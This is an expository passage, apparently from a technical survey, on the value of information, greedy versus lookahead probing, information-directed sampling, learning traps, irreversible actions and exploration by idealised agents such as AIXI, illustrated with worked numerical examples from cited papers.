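In their example, an item belongs to one of two equally likely classes. A correct label earns 1, a wrong label loses 3, and leaving the item unlabelled earns 0. Two independent tests are each right 75% of the time. Following one test is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as leaving the item unlabelled. With both tests, the agent can label the item if they agree and leave it unlabelled otherwise. Both tests are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 3 = 6/16. The second test therefore adds 6/16 after the first, but would add nothing alone.

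A greedy agent that sees no value in either test gains none of this 6/16, so greedy selection cannot, in general, guarantee a fixed share of the optimal value of information. Krause and Guestrin explain that an agent may need several observations to "convince" itself to change its action. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the value of a given set of observations to within a constant factor.

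Increasing returns also affect how an agent should divide a measurement budget. In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) found that when many options look identical before any measurement, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. For example, an engineer might want to find the fastest of 100 server settings with 100 measurements. The settings' true speeds vary with a standard deviation of 1, but each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

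Measuring every setting once and taking the apparent best gives an expected improvement of 0.25 over picking at random. Measuring only five settings, 20 times each, gives an expected improvement of about 0.48. The best setting is probably among the 95 the engineer ignores, but one noisy measurement of each would hardly help to find it. Frazier and Powell also show that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that once the agent has measured each option enough times, further measurements have diminishing returns.

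### Valuing several probes at once

Heckerman and colleagues proposed a repair for diagnostic programs that choose between two actions. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the net value of each test alone. If any is positive, run the test with the highest.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by net value and calculate the net value of running the first two, the first three and so on.
3. If any of these groups has a positive net value, run the first test on the list, then repeat the whole calculation.

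With 20 tests, this requires valuing at most 20 groups instead of about a million combinations. For large groups, the program approximates the chance that the evidence will be strong enough to change the action. Each result adds a *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one cause to its probability under the other. If results are independent once the cause is known, the sum of many weights roughly follows a normal distribution, which the program uses to calculate that chance.

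In the 90% example, each contrary result adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and each supporting result subtracts the same amount. The total must exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.20 before the agent switches repairs, so it needs at least three more contrary results than supporting ones. For a group of eight probes, the approximation gives 7.2, close to the exact value of 6.8. Even for three probes, it gives 1.7 instead of 1.5.

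The ranking can still put irrelevant tests first. When every test alone is worth 0, it orders them only by cost, so irrelevant lookups that cost less than the useful logs come before them. The agent then runs those lookups first or, if together they cost too much, never reaches the logs. The method also values each group of tests as if the agent couldn't stop partway through. Heckerman and colleagues didn't test how much the method improves decisions. They cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease in which the one-step rule caused no significant loss of accuracy, so the simpler rule may be adequate where single tests are strong.

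A batch of one repeated probe is easier to evaluate. In the 90% example, the value of a batch follows an S-shaped curve:

| Probes in the batch | Value of the batch | Average value per probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 0.63 |

Powell's reading list, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, explains that the ordinary knowledge-gradient policy can learn poorly when value follows such a curve. A variant called KG(\*) instead uses the batch size with the highest average value per measurement. Here that size is eight, so the agent starts probing if a probe costs less than 0.84.

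This limit is still too cautious because it assumes the agent runs all eight probes, although it could often stop after the first. Repeating one probe also can't reveal the value of complementary probes. For example, checking the same server eight times wouldn't show whether the two versions match.

Deeper lookahead deals with all three problems, including preparatory moves, provided that the agent's model covers what each step makes possible. It is exact planning over the next few steps, so it allows for stopping at any point. In the 90% example, a deeper search raises the highest price at which probing looks worthwhile:

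| Probes the agent considers in advance | Highest price at which it starts |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | It never starts |
| 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 1.90 |
| No limit | 2.75 |

Looking two probes ahead gains nothing over looking one ahead, so an agent that tried only a slightly deeper search might wrongly conclude that depth doesn't matter. The search also grows quickly with depth. With 20 available probes and two possible results for each, looking three probes ahead means considering 40³ = 64,000 sequences of probes and results. An agent could reserve the three-probe search for cases where the one-step rule is about to stop probing and a mistake would do great damage.

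### When looking one step ahead is enough

The one-step rule is optimal in some problems. Heckerman and colleagues report an earlier result, by Kalagnanam and Henrion, that it is optimal when the agent's utility is linear and the hypothesis determines the evidence with certainty. The two-server example fails the second condition, because matching versions may both be old or both be new, so knowing that they match doesn't determine what a check will find.

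In *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, Wang and Powell (2016) derive a performance bound for noisy measurements that applies when the value of information has diminishing returns. They show that this condition holds in a case with two alternatives.

Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, study an agent that wants to learn one unknown quantity from several sources. Each source reports a weighted sum of that quantity and some others, such as biases, plus normally distributed noise. The agent makes a fixed number of observations per round, and needs every source to learn the quantity exactly. A one-step agent chooses whichever observations will most reduce its uncertainty about the quantity in the current round. Liang and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal in three situations:

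- from the start, if the agent makes enough observations per round;
- from the start, if observing one source doesn't change how the others compare with each other;
- after some finite time, for almost all combinations of sources, however few observations the agent makes per round.

The second condition holds, for example, when one source reports the sum of the quantity and several independent biases, and each of the other sources measures one of those biases.

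Without these conditions, complementary sources can mislead the agent. In one of their examples with three sources, the best allocation of five observations is four to the first source, one to the second and none to the third. The best allocation of six is three, two and one. An agent that has made the best five observations can't reach the best six by adding one more, because it has already observed the first source four times and the best six include only three observations of it.

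Such conflicts fade as the agent learns, because each observation makes its beliefs about what the different sources measure less correlated, until it can judge each source almost independently of the others. Taking more observations per round has a similar effect, since the agent can choose complementary observations together. For a version of the problem where all sources count equally, Liang and colleagues give a formula for a number of observations per round that is always sufficient. This number can be far larger than necessary. With three sources, uncorrelated initial beliefs and as much initial uncertainty as noise, the formula gives 84, but one observation per round is enough because the second condition also holds.

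These theorems cover which source to observe, not when to stop. The model can include a penalty for observing, but it assumes that the agent decides optimally when to stop, taking later rounds into account. The 90% example has only one kind of probe, so the agent can't choose the wrong source, but it makes the mistake of stopping before its first probe. An agent can therefore sometimes choose its next probe by looking one step ahead, but still need to look further ahead to decide whether to continue.

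### When a learner never finds the better source

The favourable results depend on the agent needing every source. If it can learn from a slower source alone, it may never discover how useful the others would be together. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, describe a succession of researchers who share all their results. Each makes the one observation that will most improve current knowledge of an unknown quantity ω. They have three sources:

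X₁ = 3ω + b + noise,
X₂ = b + noise,
X₃ = ω + noise.

Here b is a fixed but unknown bias, independent of ω, and every noise term has variance 1. The first source is like a sensitive but uncalibrated gauge, the second is like a calibration test, and the third is like a cruder gauge that needs no calibration.

If the initial variance of b is above 8, the crude gauge gives the most information about ω, and calibration alone gives none. Using the crude gauge reveals nothing about b, so every later researcher faces the same choice and also picks the crude gauge. Liang and Mu call this a *learning trap*.

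In the long run, alternating between the sensitive gauge and calibration would be 2.25 times as informative per observation as using the crude gauge. The difference X₁ − X₂ measures 3ω with a noise variance of 2, whereas the sum of two crude readings measures 2ω with the same noise variance. A single calibration would be enough to make the sensitive gauge the better choice. If the variance of b starts at 10, one calibration reduces it to about 0.91, and the next sensitive reading then adds about 4.7 times as much *precision* (the inverse of the variance) as a crude reading. The one-step rule never calibrates, because calibrating has no immediate benefit.

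The researchers still learn ω eventually, but in other examples the trap can slow learning by any factor. A very patient group loses little on average if ω never changes, since even slow learning eventually gives accurate answers, but the average loss can remain large if the unknown quantities keep drifting.

Whether a trap is possible depends on how many unknowns the researchers must learn to find ω. Suppose there are K unknowns, counting ω and all the biases. Liang and Mu prove that if every minimal set of sources that reveals ω contains K sources, the researchers end up using the best set in the right proportions, whatever they believed at first. In that case, learning ω requires learning every bias too, so they find out how useful the other sources are. If a smaller set is enough to reveal ω, and the sources meet a technical independence condition, some initial beliefs lead the researchers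 to use only that set forever, even if it isn't the best. In the example, K is 2 but the crude gauge reveals ω by itself, so a trap is possible.

An additional source can therefore slow learning down. Without the crude gauge, the researchers would have to calibrate the sensitive one and would learn faster in the long run. Making the crude gauge worse can also remove the trap. If it had the same bias b as the sensitive gauge, the researchers could not learn ω without learning b.

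Liang and Mu suggest providing information about the biases directly and rewarding researchers for what they learn over many periods. For a single agent, the first remedy could mean calibrating on a schedule, even when another action has a higher one-step value. The second means scoring a calibration together with the measurements it will improve.

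## Information that does not change the decision

Entropy depends on how many answers a question could have, not on how much the answer matters, so an agent rewarded for reducing entropy chose the replica lookup over the log.

Such an agent may even give up reward to learn useless facts. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks their favourite of those shown, and the shop earns a reward of 1 if it is their overall favourite, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. The shop should show everything every time. Suppose there are 1,000 products, and the agent running the shop adds 0.2 to its score for each nat it learns about the customer's tastes. After showing everything once, it knows the favourite, so showing everything again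 scores 1. Hiding the favourite halves the reward but reveals the second favourite, a gain of ln 999 ≈ 6.9 nats, so it scores 0.5 + 1.38 = 1.88. The agent therefore hides the favourite, then has much the same reason to hide the second favourite, and so continues learning a ranking it doesn't need.

The obvious repair is to count only information about which action is best. Let A* be the action the agent would take if it knew the hidden state. A probe then scores

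H(A*) − Σₒ P(o) H(A* | o).

In the shop, A* is certain from the start, so every experiment scores zero. In the outage, scoring experiments by the information they give about A* is the same as counting only information about the cause.

Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, cite a proof that greedy selection by this score is close to optimal if the probes' results are independent once the best action is known. Often the results are still dependent. For example, a doctor's tests reveal a patient's condition, and several conditions may call for the same treatment, so one test result would help to predict the next even if the doctor already knew the right treatment.

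### Many hypotheses, few decisions

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, describe the *equivalence class determination problem*. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which fixes the result of every probe. Hypotheses that call for the same decision form a class. The agent probes until all the remaining hypotheses are in one class, aiming for the lowest average cost.

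When every hypothesis calls for a different action, the average cost of greedy information gain is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. When many hypotheses call for the same action, it can do very badly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely faults, each with a probe that detects only that fault. A restart fixes 999 of them, and the last one needs a new disk. The best plan is to run only the probe for the disk fault. But all 1,000 probes are equally informative about which fault is present, so an agent trying to identify the exact fault may need about 500 of them on average.

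Counting only information about the decision solves this example, because the disk check then scores highest. But Golovin and colleagues constructed another example in which that score fails too. It can be illustrated with a machine that has 1,024 components, one of which is faulty and needs replacing. Each component has a ten-digit binary number, and a display can show the faulty component's number, one digit per probe. There is an even chance that the display is inverted, showing every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and a further probe reveals whether it is. The agent can also check any single component directly.

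An agent can find the faulty component among 1,024 with 11 probes by checking whether the display is inverted and then reading its ten digits. But the inversion check by itself gives no information about which component is faulty. Neither does a digit by itself, since it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever component is at fault. Checking one component gains 0.011 bits and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. An agent that greedily maximizes either information gain or value of information therefore checks the components one at a time, which takes about 512 probes on average.

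With n hypotheses, this is at least n/(4 log₂ n) times the optimum. There are 2,048 hypotheses about the machine (1,024 components, with the display inverted or not), so the ratio is about 47. Golovin and colleagues prove the same lower bound for every greedy rule that scores a probe only by its effect on the probabilities of the decisions. Changing the formula for information therefore doesn't help unless the score also depends on the hypotheses within each class.

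### Cutting edges between hypotheses

Their alternative, called EC², does this as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
2. For each possible result of a probe, find the hypotheses that it would rule out. The result cuts every edge attached to one of them.
3. Run the probe with the highest expected weight of cut edges per unit of cost.
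4. Repeat until no edges remain, then make the decision that all the remaining hypotheses call for.

The machine's probes now rank the other way round:

| First probe | Information about the faulty component (bits) | Rise in the chance of a correct guess | Share of edge weight cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the display is inverted | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Read one digit | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Check one component | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

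Reading a digit leaves all 1,024 components possible, but it rules out either the normal or the inverted display for each one. That removes half of the hypotheses and about three quarters of the pairs. Each further digit halves the number of possible components, and the agent finishes after 11 probes.

Golovin and colleagues prove that the average cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, or about 16 times for the machine. The proof uses *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the weight a probe is expected to cut never increases as the agent observes more. So a probe that looks worthless now can't become valuable later, which is what happened with the digits under the other scores. The logarithm is hard to avoid, since guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than log n is NP-hard.

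However, EC² again gives some credit to useless facts. Suppose an outage has four equally likely causes, each with its own repair, and two yes/no checks that together identify the cause. Each check cuts 83% of the edge weight. Looking up which of eight replicas wrote last cuts 98%, because it rules out seven eighths of the hypotheses for every cause. If all three probes use the same resources, the agent starts with the useless one. The guarantee still holds, but splitting the hypotheses by replica makes each one less likely, which raises the guarantee's limit from 3.8 to 7.9 times the optimum. Edge cutting thus limits how much an agent wastes on irrelevant facts, whereas scoring probes by their information about the best action gives such facts no credit.

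EC² also does not account for how much the decision matters. It keeps probing until no further evidence could change the decision, even when the evidence is worth less than what it takes to get it. In the minor service, it would spend 5 to read a log worth 4.

EC² needs an extension to handle noise. Golovin and colleagues treat each pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis, which can produce a huge number of hypotheses. Chen and colleagues found that a simpler method, which multiplies the weights by the probability of each result instead of cutting edges, can score a coin flip higher than an informative test. In their example with three hypotheses, the coin flip removes a weight of 0.18 and the informative test only 0.112, because even a random result shrinks every weight. Their own rule, ECED, subtracts this effect so that pure noise scores zero. They prove that for yes/no probes with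 independent errors, ECED needs nearly as few probes as the best policy that meets a stricter error limit. Without noise, ECED is the same as EC², so it would still favour the replica lookup.

Golovin and colleagues tested a fast approximation of EC² by using it to choose questions that would reveal which of four economic theories best describes how a person makes risky choices. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10. With 1,000 simulated people who answered somewhat randomly, the approximation identified the right theory more often than greedy information gain did. Information gain did better than random questions, while greedy value of information did worse. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. Most of the 11 volunteers who then answered 30 questions each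 chose by expected value.

These results provide little information about EC² itself. The approximation uses only the probabilities of the theories, so it is one of the greedy rules that the negative theorem covers, and it would check the machine's components one at a time.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy keep the score based on A* but change how it is combined with reward. Their rule, *information-directed sampling*, is for an agent that chooses repeatedly, earning a reward and observing something each time. Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of action a, meaning how much less it is expected to earn this time than the best action would. Let g(a) be the information it is expected to give about A*. The agent finds the probabilities π(a) that minimise the *information ratio*

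Ψ(π) = (Σₐ π(a) Δ(a))² / Σₐ π(a) g(a),

and picks its action at random with those probabilities. Some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, so a program only has to compare pairs.

For example, option 1 is known to pay 1 half of the time. Option 2 pays 1 either three quarters of the time, with probability 0.2, or one quarter of the time. The expected regrets are 0.05 and 0.20, and only option 2 is informative, with a gain of 0.123 bits. If the agent chooses option 2 with probability q, the ratio is

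(0.05 + 0.15q)² / (0.123q),

which is smallest at q = 1/3. The agent therefore tries option 2 a third of the time. The one-step value of information would never try it, because a single success raises its expected payoff only to 0.46, still below 0.5. Randomness matters here too. If a rule without it ever chooses option 1, the agent learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it chooses option 1 forever.

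The ratio avoids the weighted sum's problem with units. Multiplying every reward by ten, or measuring information in nats instead of bits, multiplies the ratio by a constant, so the agent makes the same choices.

It also leads to a bound on regret. Over T choices,

expected total regret ≤ √(Ψ̄ × H(A*) × T),

where Ψ̄ is the average information ratio and H(A*) is the initial entropy of the best action. The regret from each choice is √(Ψg), and the gains can't add up to more than H(A*), because the agent can't learn more about the best action than it was missing at the start. If rewards vary by at most 1 and there are K actions, the ratio is never above K/2 with information in nats. With ten options, all equally likely to be best, and 1,000 choices, the bound is 107.

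In simulations with ten options that paid 0 or 1, the actual regret over 1,000 choices averaged 18.0. The table gives average regret for this problem, for one with normally distributed rewards, and for one where rewards depend linearly on known features of the options:

| Rule | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Normal rewards | Linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
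| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB (optimistic) | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(\*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

For the second and third problems, Russo and Van Roy used a faster version that replaces information with a variance. KG(\*) did better with normal rewards, but unlike information-directed sampling, it was given the number of choices remaining. Calculating the ratio also takes more computation. With ten options, each decision took 11 milliseconds, compared with 0.025 for Thompson sampling.

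### An action that is known to be bad

*Thompson sampling* chooses each action with the probability that it is the best. Optimistic rules, also called *upper confidence bound* rules, choose the action with the highest plausible reward. Both do well in many bandit problems, but neither chooses an action known not to be the best.

Russo and Van Roy give an example in which this is a serious mistake. One of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. This reward is at most 1/2, so the extra action is never best, but it identifies the winner. With K = 100, squared regret per bit is 0.14 for the extra action and 12 for any other. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once, for an expected regret of 0.97, and chooses the winner from then on. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, and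 optimistic rules reject it because every untried action might give 1. Both try the other actions one by one, for an expected regret of 49.5.

A pure probe is usually an action of this kind. Reading a log, for example, repairs nothing, so it is never the best action for an agent that already knows the cause, and an agent that follows either rule would never do it.

### What the ratio leaves out

Information-directed sampling assumes that the agent will have many later chances to use what it learns, but in the outage it has only one. When the configuration is 80% likely to be at fault, the agent should repair it immediately. Compared with an agent that knows the cause, an immediate repair loses 30 on average and gives no usable information, while reading the log loses 5 and gives 0.18 bits. Minimising the ratio would therefore lead the agent to read the log instead.

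Adding a replica lookup with a penalty of 1 makes the agent's choices worse. The agent now chooses the lookup three times out of four, although it gives no information about the repair, because mixing in a low-penalty action lowers the squared loss by more than it lowers the information. In a bandit problem, a low-regret action that gives no information is often the one that earns the most, so it makes sense to choose it frequently, but in the outage the lookup only delays the repair.

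The rule doesn't solve the problem of the inverted display either. Reading a digit earns no reward and, at first, gives no information about which component to replace, so it can only make the ratio worse. Russo and Van Roy also analyse a version that counts information about the whole hidden state. That version would count the digits, but it would also count irrelevant facts, and its regret bound contains the entropy of the whole state instead of H(A*).

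Squaring the regret is itself a choice about how much to explore. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, studied a family of ratios of the form

regret^(1/α) / information^(1/α − 1),

in which α = 1/2 gives the usual ratio and α = 1 ignores information. In the example with two options, changing α from 1/2 to 1/3 doubles the share of choices that go to option 2, from a third to two thirds.

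Hirling and colleagues compared these rules with the exact optimum for two coins and two possible states of the world. When both coins were equally informative, every version was optimal. When one coin was known to be fair, and so gave no information, the usual ratio led to too little exploration. Values of α near zero generally did better, but in some problems they led to too much exploration. The best α depended on the coins and on how heavily the agent discounted the future. The ratio therefore still needs tuning, even though it doesn't require an exchange rate between bits and reward.

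### A weighted sum with a guarantee

Weighted sums have a guarantee of a similar kind. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2026), in *C-IDS*, studied an agent that repeats a task in a setting with an unknown fixed feature, or *context*. Before each attempt, it chooses the policy with the highest

expected reward + τ × information about the context.

The policy with the highest expected reward is always available, so the agent will accept a lower expected reward only if the extra information makes up for it. On each attempt, the reward it expects to give up is therefore at most τ times the information it expects to gain. Over all attempts, the expected total it gives up is at most τ ln N, where N is the number of contexts. Maximising the sum therefore limits the ratio of regret to information, with regret not squared.

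The amount of reward an agent can lose to curiosity depends on what it counts as information. With two contexts, curiosity can lower its expected reward by at most 0.69τ in total, but this limit becomes very large if the agent also counts thousands of irrelevant facts. Shi and colleagues avoid this by merging contexts for which nearly the same policy is best, much as Golovin and colleagues group hypotheses that share the same best decision.

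In one test of the method, a simulated robot had to work out which side held the reward. Its position sensor was noisier on one side than the other, and this difference revealed the context. The robot's average return was 10.6, compared with −3.6 and −6.5 for two standard approximate POMDP solvers that treated the context as part of the hidden state. The solver that scored −6.5 learned nothing about the context. As in the T-maze, the information bonus probably made up for weak planning.

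Shi and colleagues also describe two earlier extensions. In 2022, Hao and Lattimore adapted information-directed sampling to reinforcement learning, with regret bounds for tasks made up of repeated episodes. In 2024, Neu, Papini and Schwartz developed an optimistic version that has similar guarantees but doesn't need a prior belief. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) calculates the ratio separately for each observed situation and takes the action with the least regret when no action would provide more information. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) uses the squared ratio for agents with several objectives.

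### In defence of useless facts

All of these rules depend on the agent knowing which decision it will face. A fact that is useless for the current task may matter for a later one, so an agent that learns broadly may be better prepared.

Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, tested this with simulated agents that explored three kinds of world, including mazes of 36 rooms, without any reward and learned where their actions led. The researchers periodically used an agent's current model to plan routes between rooms or to collect randomly placed rewards, and compared these plans with the best possible ones. Of the exploration methods, only planning several steps ahead to gain information was among the best at both tasks in every kind of world. It also beat a reward-driven learner that had practised travelling to targets it chose itself. Planning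 ahead was essential in the mazes, where an agent that maximised only its next information gain learned no faster than one that moved at random.

This is good evidence for broad learning when the later goal could be almost anything. However, any room could be a target, so no part of the map was irrelevant in the way that knowing which replica wrote last is irrelevant to the repair. Exploration also carried no penalty. In a running service, the agent can usually look up the replica when a later task requires it, so an early lookup helps only if the fact will be harder to get later or there will be no time to look it up.

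Information can also make rewards more predictable. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) simulated a forager that had to work out which of two places was more likely to have food. At each of ten steps, it could gather evidence or commit to one place, after which the better place might change. One version of the forager planned for the most reward and the other for the most information.

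The reward-seeking version usually had a higher average reward rate, by about 25–33% of the reward for a correct choice. The information-seeking version had a higher ratio of average reward to standard deviation under a wide range of conditions. It could also earn more on average in changeable or unreliable environments when both versions heavily discounted the future. In those cases, the reward-seeking version stopped gathering evidence and guessed.

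Almost everything the forager could learn was about where the reward was, as in Peterson and Verstynen's bandit tasks, so the result doesn't support collecting irrelevant facts. The advantage in reliability also depends on the other forager's goal, which Barendregt and colleagues set as maximising average reward, with no penalty for variation. If a bad day hurts an agent much more than a good day helps it, its utility function can include that, and probes that prevent bad days will then have a higher value of information.

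## Probes and actions that cannot be undone

Reading the log doesn't change the service, but some probes do damage. An engineer who suspects a database is failing can send it extra traffic to see what breaks, but that may make the outage worse.

### Probes with side effects

Suppose the outage agent can run such a load test once, with no direct deduction from its payoff. The test identifies the true cause with probability 0.95. If the database has failed, the extra traffic corrupts data and lowers the final payoff by 75. The agent sees this damage only after the repair.

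Following the test is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 before the damage. The expected damage is 0.4 × 75 = 30, which leaves 62.5. But the agent can also use the log to decide whether the test is safe enough:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Repair the configuration now | 40 |
| Run the load test and follow it | 62.5 |
| Read the log and follow it | 65 |
| Read the log, and run the load test only if the log names the configuration | 66.8 |

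If the log points to the configuration, the chance of a failed database drops to 0.143 and the expected damage from the load test to 10.7, so the test is worth running. If the log points to the database, the expected damage rises to 54.5, and the agent should make the repair without testing. The expected damage from a risky probe therefore depends on what the agent currently believes. An agent that always assumed the average damage of 30 would choose wrongly in both cases, skipping the test if the log pointed to the configuration and running it if the log pointed to the database.

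Subtracting the expected damage works here because the damage is the same whichever repair follows. If the test could destroy the backup that the database repair needs, the loss would depend on which repair the agent later needed. The formula for the value of information still covers this case if the agent uses the transition probabilities to update its belief, so that the belief includes damaged states. Even a free probe can then have a negative value, because Good's theorem, which otherwise rules this out, assumes that probes do not change the state.

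Scores based on entropy can also reward an agent for wiping the whole service. The agent then knows the resulting state exactly, so the entropy of its belief falls from 3.97 bits to 0, although it has learned nothing about the outage. Designers can prevent this by counting only information about the state before the step. But the load test gains 0.69 bits about the original cause and the log only 0.27, so an agent that maximised this information would still prefer the harmful probe. AOI avoids the problem by allowing only read-only probes.

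### The value of waiting

Task actions can also be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much it would be worth if preserved. A preserved area can still be developed later, but development can't be undone, so waiting has extra value if better information is coming. Economists call this extra value the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument, also in 1974.

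For example, suppose an action yields a reward of 10 now and later brings either +40 or −40 with equal probability. An agent that waits gives up the 10 but learns whether the later result would be +40 or −40 before deciding whether to act.

| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 40 = 10 |
| Wait, but ignore what the agent will learn | 0 |
| Wait, then act only if the result would be +40 | ½ × 40 = 20 |

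The agent should wait. A comparison that ignores later learning values waiting at 0 and recommends acting now.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two measures that people often confuse. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, or 20 − 0 = 20. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value*, from investment theory, is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the best plan if the agent had to act now or never, or 20 − 10 = 10. It equals the net value of information if waiting is treated as a probe that reduces the payoff by 10. An agent that plans over beliefs already accounts for both values, so a separate bonus for waiting would count the same benefit twice.

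A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns 4 or 0 with equal probability, so starting it now is worth 1. Waiting one period reveals the return but multiplies everything by a discount factor β. The agent then starts the project only if it will return 4, which gives a gain of 3 half the time, so waiting is worth 1.5β. Of this, β is the value of starting the project later without learning the return, and the remaining 0.5β is quasi-option value. The agent should wait if β is above 2/3. At β = 0.6 the quasi-option value is 0.3, but waiting is worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 from starting now.

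In the example with ±40, waiting is better only because the action is irreversible. If the agent could undo the action without loss after learning that the result would be −40, acting now would be worth 10 + ½ × 40 = 30. If undoing it meant losing 20, acting now and waiting would both be worth 20. A saved checkpoint, such as the one AOI makes before a repair, can therefore make it right to act sooner.

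For waiting to help, the information must also arrive whether or not the agent acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that the original argument assumed it. If the agent can learn the result only by acting, waiting is worth nothing, but the agent may still be able to act on a small scale. Suppose it carries out a tenth of the action, which yields 1 and then either +4 or −4, and completes the rest only if the result is good, which yields another 36. This plan is worth 1 + ½ × 36 = 19, compared with 10 for taking the whole action at once.

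*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the chance to learn favours keeping options open in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Optimal agents that stop exploring

The agents discussed so far knew what their probes and actions could do. The problem is harder when an agent doesn't know which steps are dangerous, and theorists study this case with idealised agents. The best known is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It gives every computable environment some initial probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Like an agent that plans exactly over beliefs, it explores only when it expects exploring to increase that total.

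An agent is *asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in every one of them, it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI lacks this property for the class of computable environments, and extended the result to any fixed prior. AIXI may stop exploring too early and never find the best policy.

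Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. A safe action always pays ½. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts paying. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are discounted averages per step. The risky action pays from the very beginning with probability 0.25, so trying it once at the start is worth at least

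0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

The agent therefore returns to the safe action. The safe action reveals nothing about the risky one, so the agent's belief never changes and it never tries the risky action again. If the risky action starts yielding reward at step 150, the agent misses half of the possible reward from then on, even though its decision was right given what it believed.

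The outcome depends heavily on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any computable policy, such as "do nothing". The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but yields zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this "hell", so its belief in it stays constant.

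Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many actions and observations. They prove that for any ε above 0, some prior of this kind makes obeying the policy the only optimal choice whenever the policy's expected future reward is above ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives hell a probability of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so departing from the policy is worth at most 0.09. The agent will therefore stick to a policy worth 0.11 even if another would earn almost 1. The prior is contrived, but it still gives every computable environment some probability, so a prior this broad does not guarantee good behaviour. In pure prediction, however, observations arrive whatever the agent does, and changing the prior in a comparable way adds only a limited number of errors.

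Economists have found similar failures in more ordinary settings. Suppose a shop doesn't know which of two demand curves it faces. At price x, the chance of a sale is either 0.7 − 0.2x or 0.5 − 0.1x. If the shop thinks both are equally likely, the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer is $2. But at $2 the chance of a sale is 0.3 on both curves, so the shop learns nothing from its sales and keeps the same price. The best price is $1.75 on the first curve and $2.50 on the second, so the shop loses 2% or 4% of its possible revenue forever.

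This kind of learning trap, unlike those described earlier, can catch even agents that take future learning into account. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, study agents with finitely many hypotheses, a continuous range of actions and one action that reveals nothing. They give conditions under which an optimal agent's beliefs can, with positive probability, converge to a point where it chooses the uninformative action. The agent experiments less as its belief approaches that point, so the belief moves away more slowly. Their proof requires the agent to discount the future heavily. A patient agent generally avoids actions that reveal almost nothing.

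### Agents that try everything

Designers could instead require asymptotic optimality, which forces the agent to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is dangerous. Their main theorem has two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and its expected future reward itself converges to the best possible, not just on average over time.
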